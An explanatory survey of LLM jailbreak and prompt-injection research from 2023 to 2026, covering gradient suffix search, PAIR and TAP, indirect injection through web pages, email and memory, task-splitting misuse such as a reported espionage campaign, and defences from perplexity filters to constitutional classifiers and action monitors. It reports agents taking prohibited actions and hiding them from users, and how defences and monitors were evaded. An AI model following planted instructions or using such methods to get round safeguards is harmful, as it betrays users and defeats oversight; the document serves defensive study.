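In the last column, the attacker had four attempts, and an attack on PaLM 2 counted as a success if any of eight answers was harmful. Even so, the single suffixes succeeded far more often than the plain requests on every model except Claude 2. GPT-3.5 may have been the most vulnerable because Vicuna's developers had trained Vicuna on ChatGPT's answers, the situation Perez and colleagues had described.

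When other researchers later tried suffixes developed on Vicuna against a January 2024 version of GPT-4, only 4% worked. Zou and colleagues had shared their results with OpenAI before publication, which may have helped it block the attack, but the later test also used different requests and a different judge.

### Search by an attacking model

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR, a search method that does not use gradients. One language model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it is not, the attacking model uses the prompt, the reply and the verdict to write another prompt. The search therefore optimises the judge's verdict. It needs only the target's replies, so it works directly on hosted models.

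PAIR was also much faster and cheaper. Each jailbreak of Vicuna took an average of 34 seconds and cost about three cents, whereas gradient search took 1.8 hours on a data-centre GPU. With at most 90 queries per request, PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, 73% to Google's Gemini Pro, 51% to GPT-3.5 and 48% to GPT-4. Its success rates were much lower on Llama 2 (4%), Claude 1 (3%) and Claude 2 (0%). The true rates were probably higher, because Meta's Llama Guard, which judged the responses, had missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators identified in a preliminary test.

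Most of the attacks PAIR found were familiar. Chao and colleagues told the attacking model to use role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority, and role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes on Vicuna. Refining the prompts mattered less than the method's design suggests. Most successes came in the first or second round, and 30 parallel conversations of only three rounds each worked well. Some of PAIR's advantage over hand-written prompts therefore comes from having many attempts. Ten popular templates from JailbreakChat had an average success rate of 3% on GPT-4, but that is the rate for trying a single template.

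The success rate also depended on the attacking model. Attacks on Vicuna succeeded for 88% of requests when Mixtral, an open-weight model, was the attacker and 69% when GPT-3.5 was, perhaps because GPT-3.5's own safety training interfered.

Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR with a method called TAP, which writes several variations of each prompt and discards the unpromising ones before the target sees them. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries, while the best earlier method reached 60% with 37.7. Writing several variations produced most of the gain. Without this step, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 84% to 48%. Discarding the weak variations roughly halved the number of queries. TAP's success rate also stayed high, with fewer than 50 queries, when Llama Guard checked the target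 models' answers.

Other methods started from prompts that people had written. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. GPTFuzzer repeatedly alters templates to produce new ones, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve prompts that still read as normal text.

### The first defences

Suffixes from gradient search mostly look like gibberish, and the earliest defence took advantage of that. In August 2023 Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed detecting them by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

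perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

Random strings have higher perplexity than normal sentences, so a filter can block prompts above a perplexity threshold, but this stops only attacks that use unnatural-looking text.

SmoothLLM, a defense from October 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. A suffix that depends on its exact characters stops working after these changes, but a prompt that persuades through its meaning may still work.

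Chao and colleagues tested both defences on prompts from PAIR and from gradient search. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack still succeeded.

| Target and attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, gradient search | 56% | 3% | 5% |
| Vicuna, PAIR | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, gradient search | 57% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, PAIR | 51% | 17% | 10% |
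| GPT-4, gradient search | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4, PAIR | 48% | 40% | 25% |

Both defences stopped nearly all gradient-search attacks, but PAIR's attacks succeeded much more often, especially against the filter. PAIR generated its prompts against undefended models, so these figures do not show how well it could do if it searched against the defended ones.

Adversarial training is a more ambitious defence, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right response to each attack. With image classifiers, this gave real robustness only when the training program generated new attacks throughout, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. Training on a fixed collection of attacks works only if future attackers use something similar. Zou and colleagues left open whether adversarial training would work for language models. One obstacle is probably time, because each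 suffix takes nearly two hours to find and a developer could not generate many new ones during training.

A fourth group of defences works on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in these numbers that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. Adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Suffixes found by gradient search work by suppressing it. Circuit Breakers, a defence from 2024, trains a model to divert representations that lead to harmful output before they produce any. Other defences monitor the representations and block suspicious prompts. Both approaches work only if an attacker can't get harmful output without producing the internal pattern that the defence detects.

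### Why tests on old attacks mislead

Most researchers tested these defences on a fixed list of known jailbreaks, or ran a standard search without adapting it to the defence. But an attacker can choose the method after seeing the defence, so the rate that matters is

worst-case success rate = the highest rate that any available attack reaches against this defence

An old attack's success rate can only be a lower bound on this. The bound is often very loose, because people chose the old prompts for their success on a model without the defence. If the designer also used those prompts to train or tune the defence, the test is close to checking whether the defence has memorised them.

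Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured the difference on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted four kinds of attack: gradient search, an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the changes, and human-written attacks from a competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successes by hand, because an automated search can find attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successful.

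| Defence | Approach | Meant to stop | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Wording that emphasises the user's task | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Protective text found by gradient search | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training that changes internal representations | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known attacks | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
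| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Prompt injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test phrase | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run with a hidden prompt | Prompt injection | 95% |

For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the same benchmark's ready-made attacks had given success rates as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported 2%.

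Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, so most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, but those two failed almost completely. The tests also favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers put no tight limit on computing power, and their search against the detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker often would not have.

The results against MELON give some idea of how much it helps an attacker to know how a defence works. The automated search succeeded in 76% of cases without this information and 95% with it, so secrecy protected the defender in only about a fifth of cases. The human participants had limited information and still broke every scenario they faced, though a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. On a selected subset of those scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%.

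### JBShield before and after an adaptive attack

*JBShield* (2025) introduced a defence that looks for two patterns in a model's internal representations. One, the "toxic concept", separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The other, the "jailbreak concept", separates jailbreaks from the same harmful requests in plain form. JBShield gives each prompt a score for both and blocks it only if

toxic score ≥ toxic threshold **and** jailbreak score ≥ jailbreak threshold

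A second component can also adjust the model's representations while the model runs. It strengthens the toxic concept, so that the model detects the danger, and weakens the jailbreak concept.

JBShield's designers tested it against an adaptive attack that changed the objective of gradient search to target the two concepts. They reported that the attack had a 0% success rate on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. Derya and Sunar noted in *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026) that the original paper did not describe this attack in detail and that no code for it was public. They designed their own adaptive attack and tested it on the same model with 100 harmful requests.

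First they changed the search so that it only suppressed the refusal direction. It produced suffixes for 98 of the requests, but only 6.1% succeeded because JBShield caught nearly all of them. Then they ignored refusal and searched for suffixes that would evade the detector. The best version lowered only the toxic score and succeeded 50.0% of the time. The other half of its suffixes got past JBShield but didn't obtain harmful answers. Combining the two aims raised the success rate to 53.4%. JBShield blocks a prompt only when both the toxic and jailbreak scores are high, so lowering the toxic score was enough, even though the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for all these suffixes.

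The percentages count only requests for which the search produced a suffix, which were 88 for the combined attack and 94 for the detector-only one. Each attack succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests, so by this measure combining the aims gained nothing over attacking the toxic score alone. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples and attacked it again, the success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. With the original setting, the success rate against the component that adjusts the representations was 30.7%.

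They also built a replacement, which measures the refusal direction at 15 points in the model and blocks prompts that fit neither the usual harmless pattern nor the usual harmful one. It caught all 164 of their earlier suffixes while blocking about 5% of ordinary prompts. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps on average.

This result is promising, but the replacement's designers tested it themselves, on one model and with one style of attack. It also caught fewer of some older attacks than JBShield did. It detected 58% of PAIR's prompts, compared with 77% for JBShield, probably because PAIR's prompts closely resemble harmless ones in both their wording and the model's internal representations.

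### What raising the cost is worth

A defender can reply that a safeguard need not be unbreakable to be useful. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, accepting that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks. They tested whether a defence can be broken at all, and they argue that one that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours does not provide true security. But many would-be attackers, like the amateurs who traded prompts in 2023, have neither such a cluster nor the skill to use one.

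How much protection the extra cost provides depends on how widely an attacker can use the result. Roughly,

cost per harmful answer = cost of the search ÷ number of answers it unlocks + cost of each use

Even an expensive search costs very little per answer if it finds one suffix that works on thousands of requests and somebody posts it online. The extra cost matters more when the attacker needs a new search for every request, as with PAIR or the attack on JBShield. Even then, the total can be small if the original cost was low, since thirteen times PAIR's three cents is 39 cents.

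The average can also hide easy targets. Against the replacement for JBShield, the best attack took 514.5 steps on average, but its successful attempts averaged only 181. Most of the extra steps went into requests on which it failed, so an attacker who gave up early on those would need far fewer steps.

An attack that needs many queries may be easier to defend against than one that needs a lot of computing, because each query gives the provider another chance to notice the attacker. A gradient search that needed 256,000 queries to a hosted model would be easy to spot or to stop with a rate limit. PAIR's 90 queries might not be, and an attacker who develops a suffix on an open-weight model sends the provider nothing until the suffix is ready.

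### From the precedent to the broken defence

| | Gradient search | Prompts rewritten from the target's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | 2013, adversarial examples for image classifiers | February 2022, automated testing by Perez and colleagues |
| First public attack | July 2023 | October 12, 2023, with PAIR |
| First documented defence | August 2023, the perplexity filter | October 2023, SmoothLLM, with results against PAIR by July 2024 |
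| Defence broken | From October 2023, by attacks that write readable prompts | Only ever partial, since 39% of requests to Vicuna still succeeded |

Researchers proposed a defence against gradient search about a month after the attack appeared, although it was not a safeguard in a product. Later defences appeared to last longer. JBShield went 15 months before Derya and Sunar published their attack on it, and Circuit Breakers, from 2024, had been broken by October 2025 at the latest. These intervals mostly reflect how long it took somebody to make a serious attempt and publish it. The attack on JBShield needed only about 40 search steps per request on average.

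Perez and colleagues had warned of automated attacks 17 months before the first one in the table, but did not say when they would come or how they would work. The history of image classifiers supported the more specific forecast that filters would fail once attackers took them into account. Zou and colleagues made that point about detectors in July 2023, a month before the perplexity filter appeared. In 2025, researchers were still publishing defences they had tested only on fixed lists of old prompts.

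## 2023 to 2026: attacks delivered through tools and agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the conversation, replies or calls a tool such as a search engine or an email program, reads what the tool returns, and continues. Developers began connecting chatbots to tools within months of ChatGPT's release, and agents soon did more work without human help. In tests by the AI Security Institute, the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 the figure was over 40%. People also increasingly trusted agents with high-stakes actions such as transferring assets.

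In the attacks covered so far, the user was the attacker and the harm came from the text the model produced. Prompt injection lets someone other than the user attack an agent, which can then cause harm by making a payment or deleting a file. An agent that keeps notes between conversations may also store the attacker's instructions and follow them again later.

### The warnings of 2022 and 2023

In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble told OpenAI that a user's text could override the instructions a developer had given GPT-3. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name "prompt injection" for this attack that September. The same year, Twitter users tricked a bot that promoted remote work into revealing its hidden instructions. In these early cases the attackers sent their text to the model themselves.

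*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) described indirect prompt injection, the more dangerous version of prompt injection, which uses hidden instructions. Before comparable products were on sale, the researchers built a mock assistant that could search the web, handle email and keep notes, and their attacks worked on it.

The researchers also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, by hiding text in the code of a web page open in the browser. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak prompt, but it followed such prompts when it read them on a page. Microsoft had apparently filtered what users typed but not what the chatbot read on web pages. The hidden text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, and the chatbot worked out how to do so without the attacker planning each step. It asked a user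 posing as a journalist about work and pen names, then offered a personalised link.

The paper gave examples but no success rates, and one attack worked poorly. Instructions in a code comment influenced GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, in small examples but much less in larger projects. Other scenarios from the paper later turned up in products:

| Scenario in the 2023 paper | Later case |
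|---|---|
| A web page steers a chatbot's summary of search results | December 2024: hidden text got ChatGPT's search tool to give a positive assessment despite negative reviews |
| Instructions persist in an assistant's memory | February 2025: Johann Rehberger planted instructions in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini |
| An email makes an assistant send out private data | June 2025: Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot |

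People testing the products found all three. Microsoft had patched Copilot before the disclosure and knew of no affected customers. By 2025, other people were using hidden instructions for their own benefit, mostly in petty ways. Some academics hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers, and some job applicants hid text in their résumés to influence AI screening. These cases came to light about two years after the warning. Earlier cases may well have gone undetected, because victims often see no sign that a hidden instruction has worked.

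### The 2025 competition

*Not what you've signed up for* showed that the attacks were possible, and a public competition later measured how often they worked. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with the AI Security Institute from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models. The models acted as agents in 44 scenarios with simulated tools and written rules. In one, a medical clerk's assistant was not allowed to reveal another patient's records. Participants could chat with the agent or plant text in the data it read. An AI judge scored the results, and human experts could review appeals.

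More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) produced rule violations. Participants got every model to break its rules, for every kind of behaviour they were trying to elicit. The rates in the table are higher because they are measured per user session, and a session could probably contain several attempts.

| Violation | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
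| Adopting a conflicting objective | 7.0% | no result |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Prohibited actions were the hardest violation to elicit by chatting but the easiest to elicit through planted text. One plausible reason is that refusal training teaches models to refuse harmful requests from users but includes fewer examples of harmful instructions in tool results. That would be another case of mismatched generalisation. The comparison isn't controlled, though, since participants chose their own targets and methods and the scenarios differed.

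Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With ten tries per behaviour, most models broke the rules on nearly every behaviour. The test is harsh because every attack had already worked on some model, but it is a fair imitation of an attacker who copies what others have found. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the results, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred to other models. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, and more capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all.

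### Agents in late 2025 and 2026

A second competition, in late 2025, allowed only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply, which is often all a user reads. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

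These rates understate how often attackers hijacked the agents, because an attack also had to be hidden to count as a success. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions for the reply. For Opus 4.5, only about a quarter of the harmful actions did. The rules also limited attackers to a single turn, but otherwise favoured them, since they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for.

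An average rate also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers should have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios, but they succeeded in 13 (35%). Attempts were not spread evenly across scenarios, but the gap suggests that some tasks were much riskier than others.

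Attacks transferred mostly from more robust models to less robust ones. The 44 saved attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, so an attacker who gets past Opus 4.5 has a good chance against the rest. None of the saved attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

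Gray Swan has repeated the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. By that autumn, attacks saved from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They had 16 copies of Gemini 4 Argon search together for injections, sharing notes and their best attempts, with up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

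| Model under attack | First 150 attempts | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three, all open-weight models, failed in almost every scenario. The newest Gemini did far better than its predecessors but still failed in a third of scenarios.

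These figures need careful interpretation because the attackers tried to trigger only harmless actions. In one scenario, the user asked to book a tutoring session and the planted text told the agent to log somebody's blood pressure. Kurakin and colleagues chose such actions deliberately, to measure only whether a model follows planted instructions. A model that generally does so may still refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft. Real attackers usually want something that looks worse, although a series of harmless steps can add up to a harmful one. The researchers had also turned off the defences that Google puts around Gemini.

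A separate test on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older set of agent tasks, left those defences on. GLM-5.3, attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, succeeded in six scenarios within 25 attempts. The tasks, the attacker and the number of attempts all differed from the main test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the defences.

Two other tests from 2026 show that success rates depend heavily on the particular attack. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tried one fixed attack on 45 models, and the success rate ranged from 0% on Claude Fable 5 to 100% on GPT-5.4. Across 50 varied prompts, however, the models attempted a forbidden deletion 12.9% of the time on average. *INFUSE* (2026) found that the agent was compromised in 19.6% of attacked runs according to an AI judge, and in 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check.

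### Splitting a harmful project into harmless tasks

A user with harmful aims can also exploit an agent without planting anything. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call the method a decomposition attack and define it roughly as follows:

harmful project = task 1 + task 2 + … + task *k*, where the tasks achieve the harm together but no single task does

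Judging each message more accurately would not help a filter that checks them one at a time, because the evidence of harm is in the combination of messages. Blocking the individual tasks would also block honest users, such as companies that scan their own networks for weaknesses.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (June 2024), a weak model wrote harmless tasks related to a malicious one, a stronger model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as examples when attempting the malicious one. Every weak model tested did better with this help than alone, and better than the strong models did when given the malicious task directly. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) adds that the attacker does not have to trick the strong model, because each question is innocuous by itself. The method helped attackers more with questions about biology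 than with questions about cyberattacks, where the gain was modest.

The best-documented case nevertheless involved cyberattacks. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The group's software divided each operation into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking credentials, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. The software tracked the overall operation, so the instances did not need to be told about it.

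Besides splitting the work, the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to persuading Claude. The group had combined role-play, the oldest family of jailbreaks, with the newer method of splitting. Each made the other more convincing, because a real security tester would ask for such tasks.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, making several requests per second at its peak. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity and banned accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation. It then expanded its detection methods and improved its classifiers for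 cyberattacks, but did not publish figures on how well they worked. Anthropic is the only source for this account, and it could see only what the group did with Claude.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the method had spread to every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available software reproduces much of the group's system. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised the AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

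### Monitors that judge what the agent does

A monitor that reads the whole run is more likely to detect the pattern. Pramod and colleagues compared 17 versions of such monitors on about 6,200 transcripts, including both split projects and prompt injections. Some judged the content of the conversation and others judged the agent's actions. The researchers scored each monitor by AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On injections, monitors of actions reached 0.99 and monitors of content only 0.52. On split projects, monitors of actions reached 0.95.

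A monitor can score well at spotting harm somewhere in a transcript without warning in time. In one example, at message 25 the agent agrees to send a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data. A warning at message 1 would have no basis, and one at message 71 would be too late. Every monitor was poor at warning within the right interval on split projects, even though that interval was typically ten messages long, compared with two for injections.

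The transcripts also made the task easier than it would be in real use. Another model wrote the agent's side and, for split projects, the tool results. The researchers also allowed the monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless runs, which is more than a company with millions of users could review. Showing a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over many code changes, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

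### Defences against planted instructions

Training a model to rank instructions by source changes the product less than any other defence. In April 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank text from tools. Newer models resist attacks better, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from ranking. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Models trained to rank instructions, including GPT-5, still followed injections written by an attacking model that had learned through trial and error. Training against known injections had also failed to stop the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

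An agent that resists an attack may still fail to finish its work, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt it. In *INFUSE*, attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, one of the lower rates. But the model completed 52.6% of user tasks under attack, down from 75.0% without an attack.

Limiting an agent's permissions works even when the model follows a planted instruction. In the main test by Kurakin and colleagues, every planted instruction called for a tool from a field unrelated to the user's task, so an agent with only the tools for its task could not have carried out any of them. This protection is much weaker when the harmful action resembles the job. In one scenario from the competition, an assistant sorting email marks a message about an urgent contract deadline as read, using the same permission it needs for legitimate work. Removing the ability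 to send messages may not prevent leaks either, since Greshake and colleagues showed that an agent can pass data to an attacker in the web address it requests. Limiting permissions also makes an agent less flexible, because somebody has to decide beforehand what each task will require.

A stricter approach separates data from commands. Developers can stop SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, so designs such as CaMeL, which Kurakin and colleagues list among the defences, put the separation in the software around the model. These designs generally settle the steps from the user's request and keep untrusted text from adding new ones. An email can then supply a meeting date, which may be false, but cannot start a bank transfer. The agent also becomes less useful for requests such as "do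 what this email asks", where the user wants it to follow instructions in what it reads.

Agents can also ask a person to confirm risky actions. This works only if the person sees the action itself, because a hijacked agent may describe it misleadingly. Dziemian and colleagues consider full logs too long for people to check effectively. Frequent requests also use up some of the time the agent was meant to save, and people may start approving them without reading.

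Asking users to confirm important steps does nothing against task splitting, because the user is the attacker. In the espionage campaign, the attackers approved these steps. Ranking instructions has the same limitation, because it protects the user's wishes from outsiders. To stop attacks by both outsiders and users, a provider has to monitor its users as well as protect them.

### When the warnings and defences came

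| | Indirect prompt injection | Task splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | February 2023, Greshake and colleagues | June 2024, *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* |
| First documented attack on a deployed product | Spring 2023, on Bing Chat, by the same researchers | September 2025, when Anthropic detected the espionage campaign |
| First documented defence | December 2023, in an experiment by Jingwei Yi and colleagues | 2025, experimental monitors; November 2025, Anthropic's expanded detection |

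Defenders took about ten months to respond to indirect injection, counting an experimental defence. They took at most 17 months to respond to task splitting, if Anthropic's measures count even though no results have been published.

Both warnings were more specific than the theory that had predicted attacks in other languages. Greshake and colleagues identified the channel and several consequences while the products were still new, and the 2024 paper demonstrated splitting 15 months before Anthropic found a state-sponsored group using it. Neither warning included an estimate of when real attackers would follow. Anthropic had predicted that AI would become more capable of such operations but was surprised by how quickly this happened at scale.

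## 2025 and 2026: layered safeguards and the rising cost of an attack

Until 2025, most of a chatbot's protection came from the model's own refusal training, and all the attack families described so far had got past it. The leading developers then began adding safeguards around their models, starting with subjects where misuse could kill the most people, above all biological weapons. They concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, because a trick that works once is of limited use to someone trying to make such a weapon. That person needs detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

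### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic trains input and output classifiers from a list of written rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules set out what to allow, such as a recipe for mustard, and what to block, such as a recipe for mustard gas.

A model without refusal training writes requests and answers that fall under each rule. Software then translates these examples, paraphrases them, and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also generates new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. The researchers fine-tune two language models as classifiers on the results and on many harmless conversations, which keep the classifiers from blocking too much. To cover a new danger, the researchers change the rules and generate new examples.

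This addresses the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described in 2023, because the classifiers are trained on the same forbidden content in many languages and disguises. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model, since the output classifier might not recognise forbidden content in a coded answer.

The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After every token it estimates

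*p*(the complete answer will be harmful | the answer so far)

and it stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. The software around the classifier has to work too. During testing, an error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on that error.

### Paid attackers against the first versions

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 of them actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard, but none contained fully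 detailed answers to more than five.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. How much a partial jailbreak matters depends on how many answers the attacker needs. The most successful participant got full detail on six of the ten questions across all attempts, and Sharma and colleagues used that rate to estimate the effect on a project with many steps. In a simplified version of their calculation,

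chance of getting every answer = 0.6^*N*

for a project that needs *N* detailed answers, each available independently with a probability of 60%. With ten answers, the chance is 0.6%. Real attackers would probably do better than this, because they can look up missing answers elsewhere or choose a different route.

Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that scored points for their length. The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

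A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, was much more practical. It cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, as mentioned earlier, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 19, or 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The 4.4% came from a fixed set of attacks that people could not adjust to this version's responses, though some were designed to get past classifiers. Anthropic then opened a demonstration of the system to the public. Its post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration between February 3 and 10, 2025. The system held for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case of one.

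The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, so familiar types of attack still worked when people adapted them to the new defence. The demonstration favoured the attackers in two ways. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to find that out in a laboratory. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week.

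### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two general weaknesses found in further testing. Attackers could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, such as a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

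Both tricks can make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the separate input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To cut the cost, they put a cheap check in front of it and sent it only the suspicious exchanges:

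cost per exchange ≈ cost of the first check + share passed on × cost of the second check

In an earlier version, the first check was a small language model that used about a third as much compute as the second check and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the second check on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the two checks together used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final version replaces the small model with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already computed while reading and writing. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier figure.

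Probes also help because they make different mistakes from a separate classifier. When the probe passes an exchange on to the classifier, the system combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final answer. Derya and Sunar showed that manipulating them is possible in their attack on JBShield, but they had access to the model's parameters, which Claude's users don't have.

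The table counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
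| Small model first, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute use is clear, and Anthropic puts the final system's use at about 1% of the compute needed to run the model. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few high-risk jailbreaks were found. At the older system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the older rate, which is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps.

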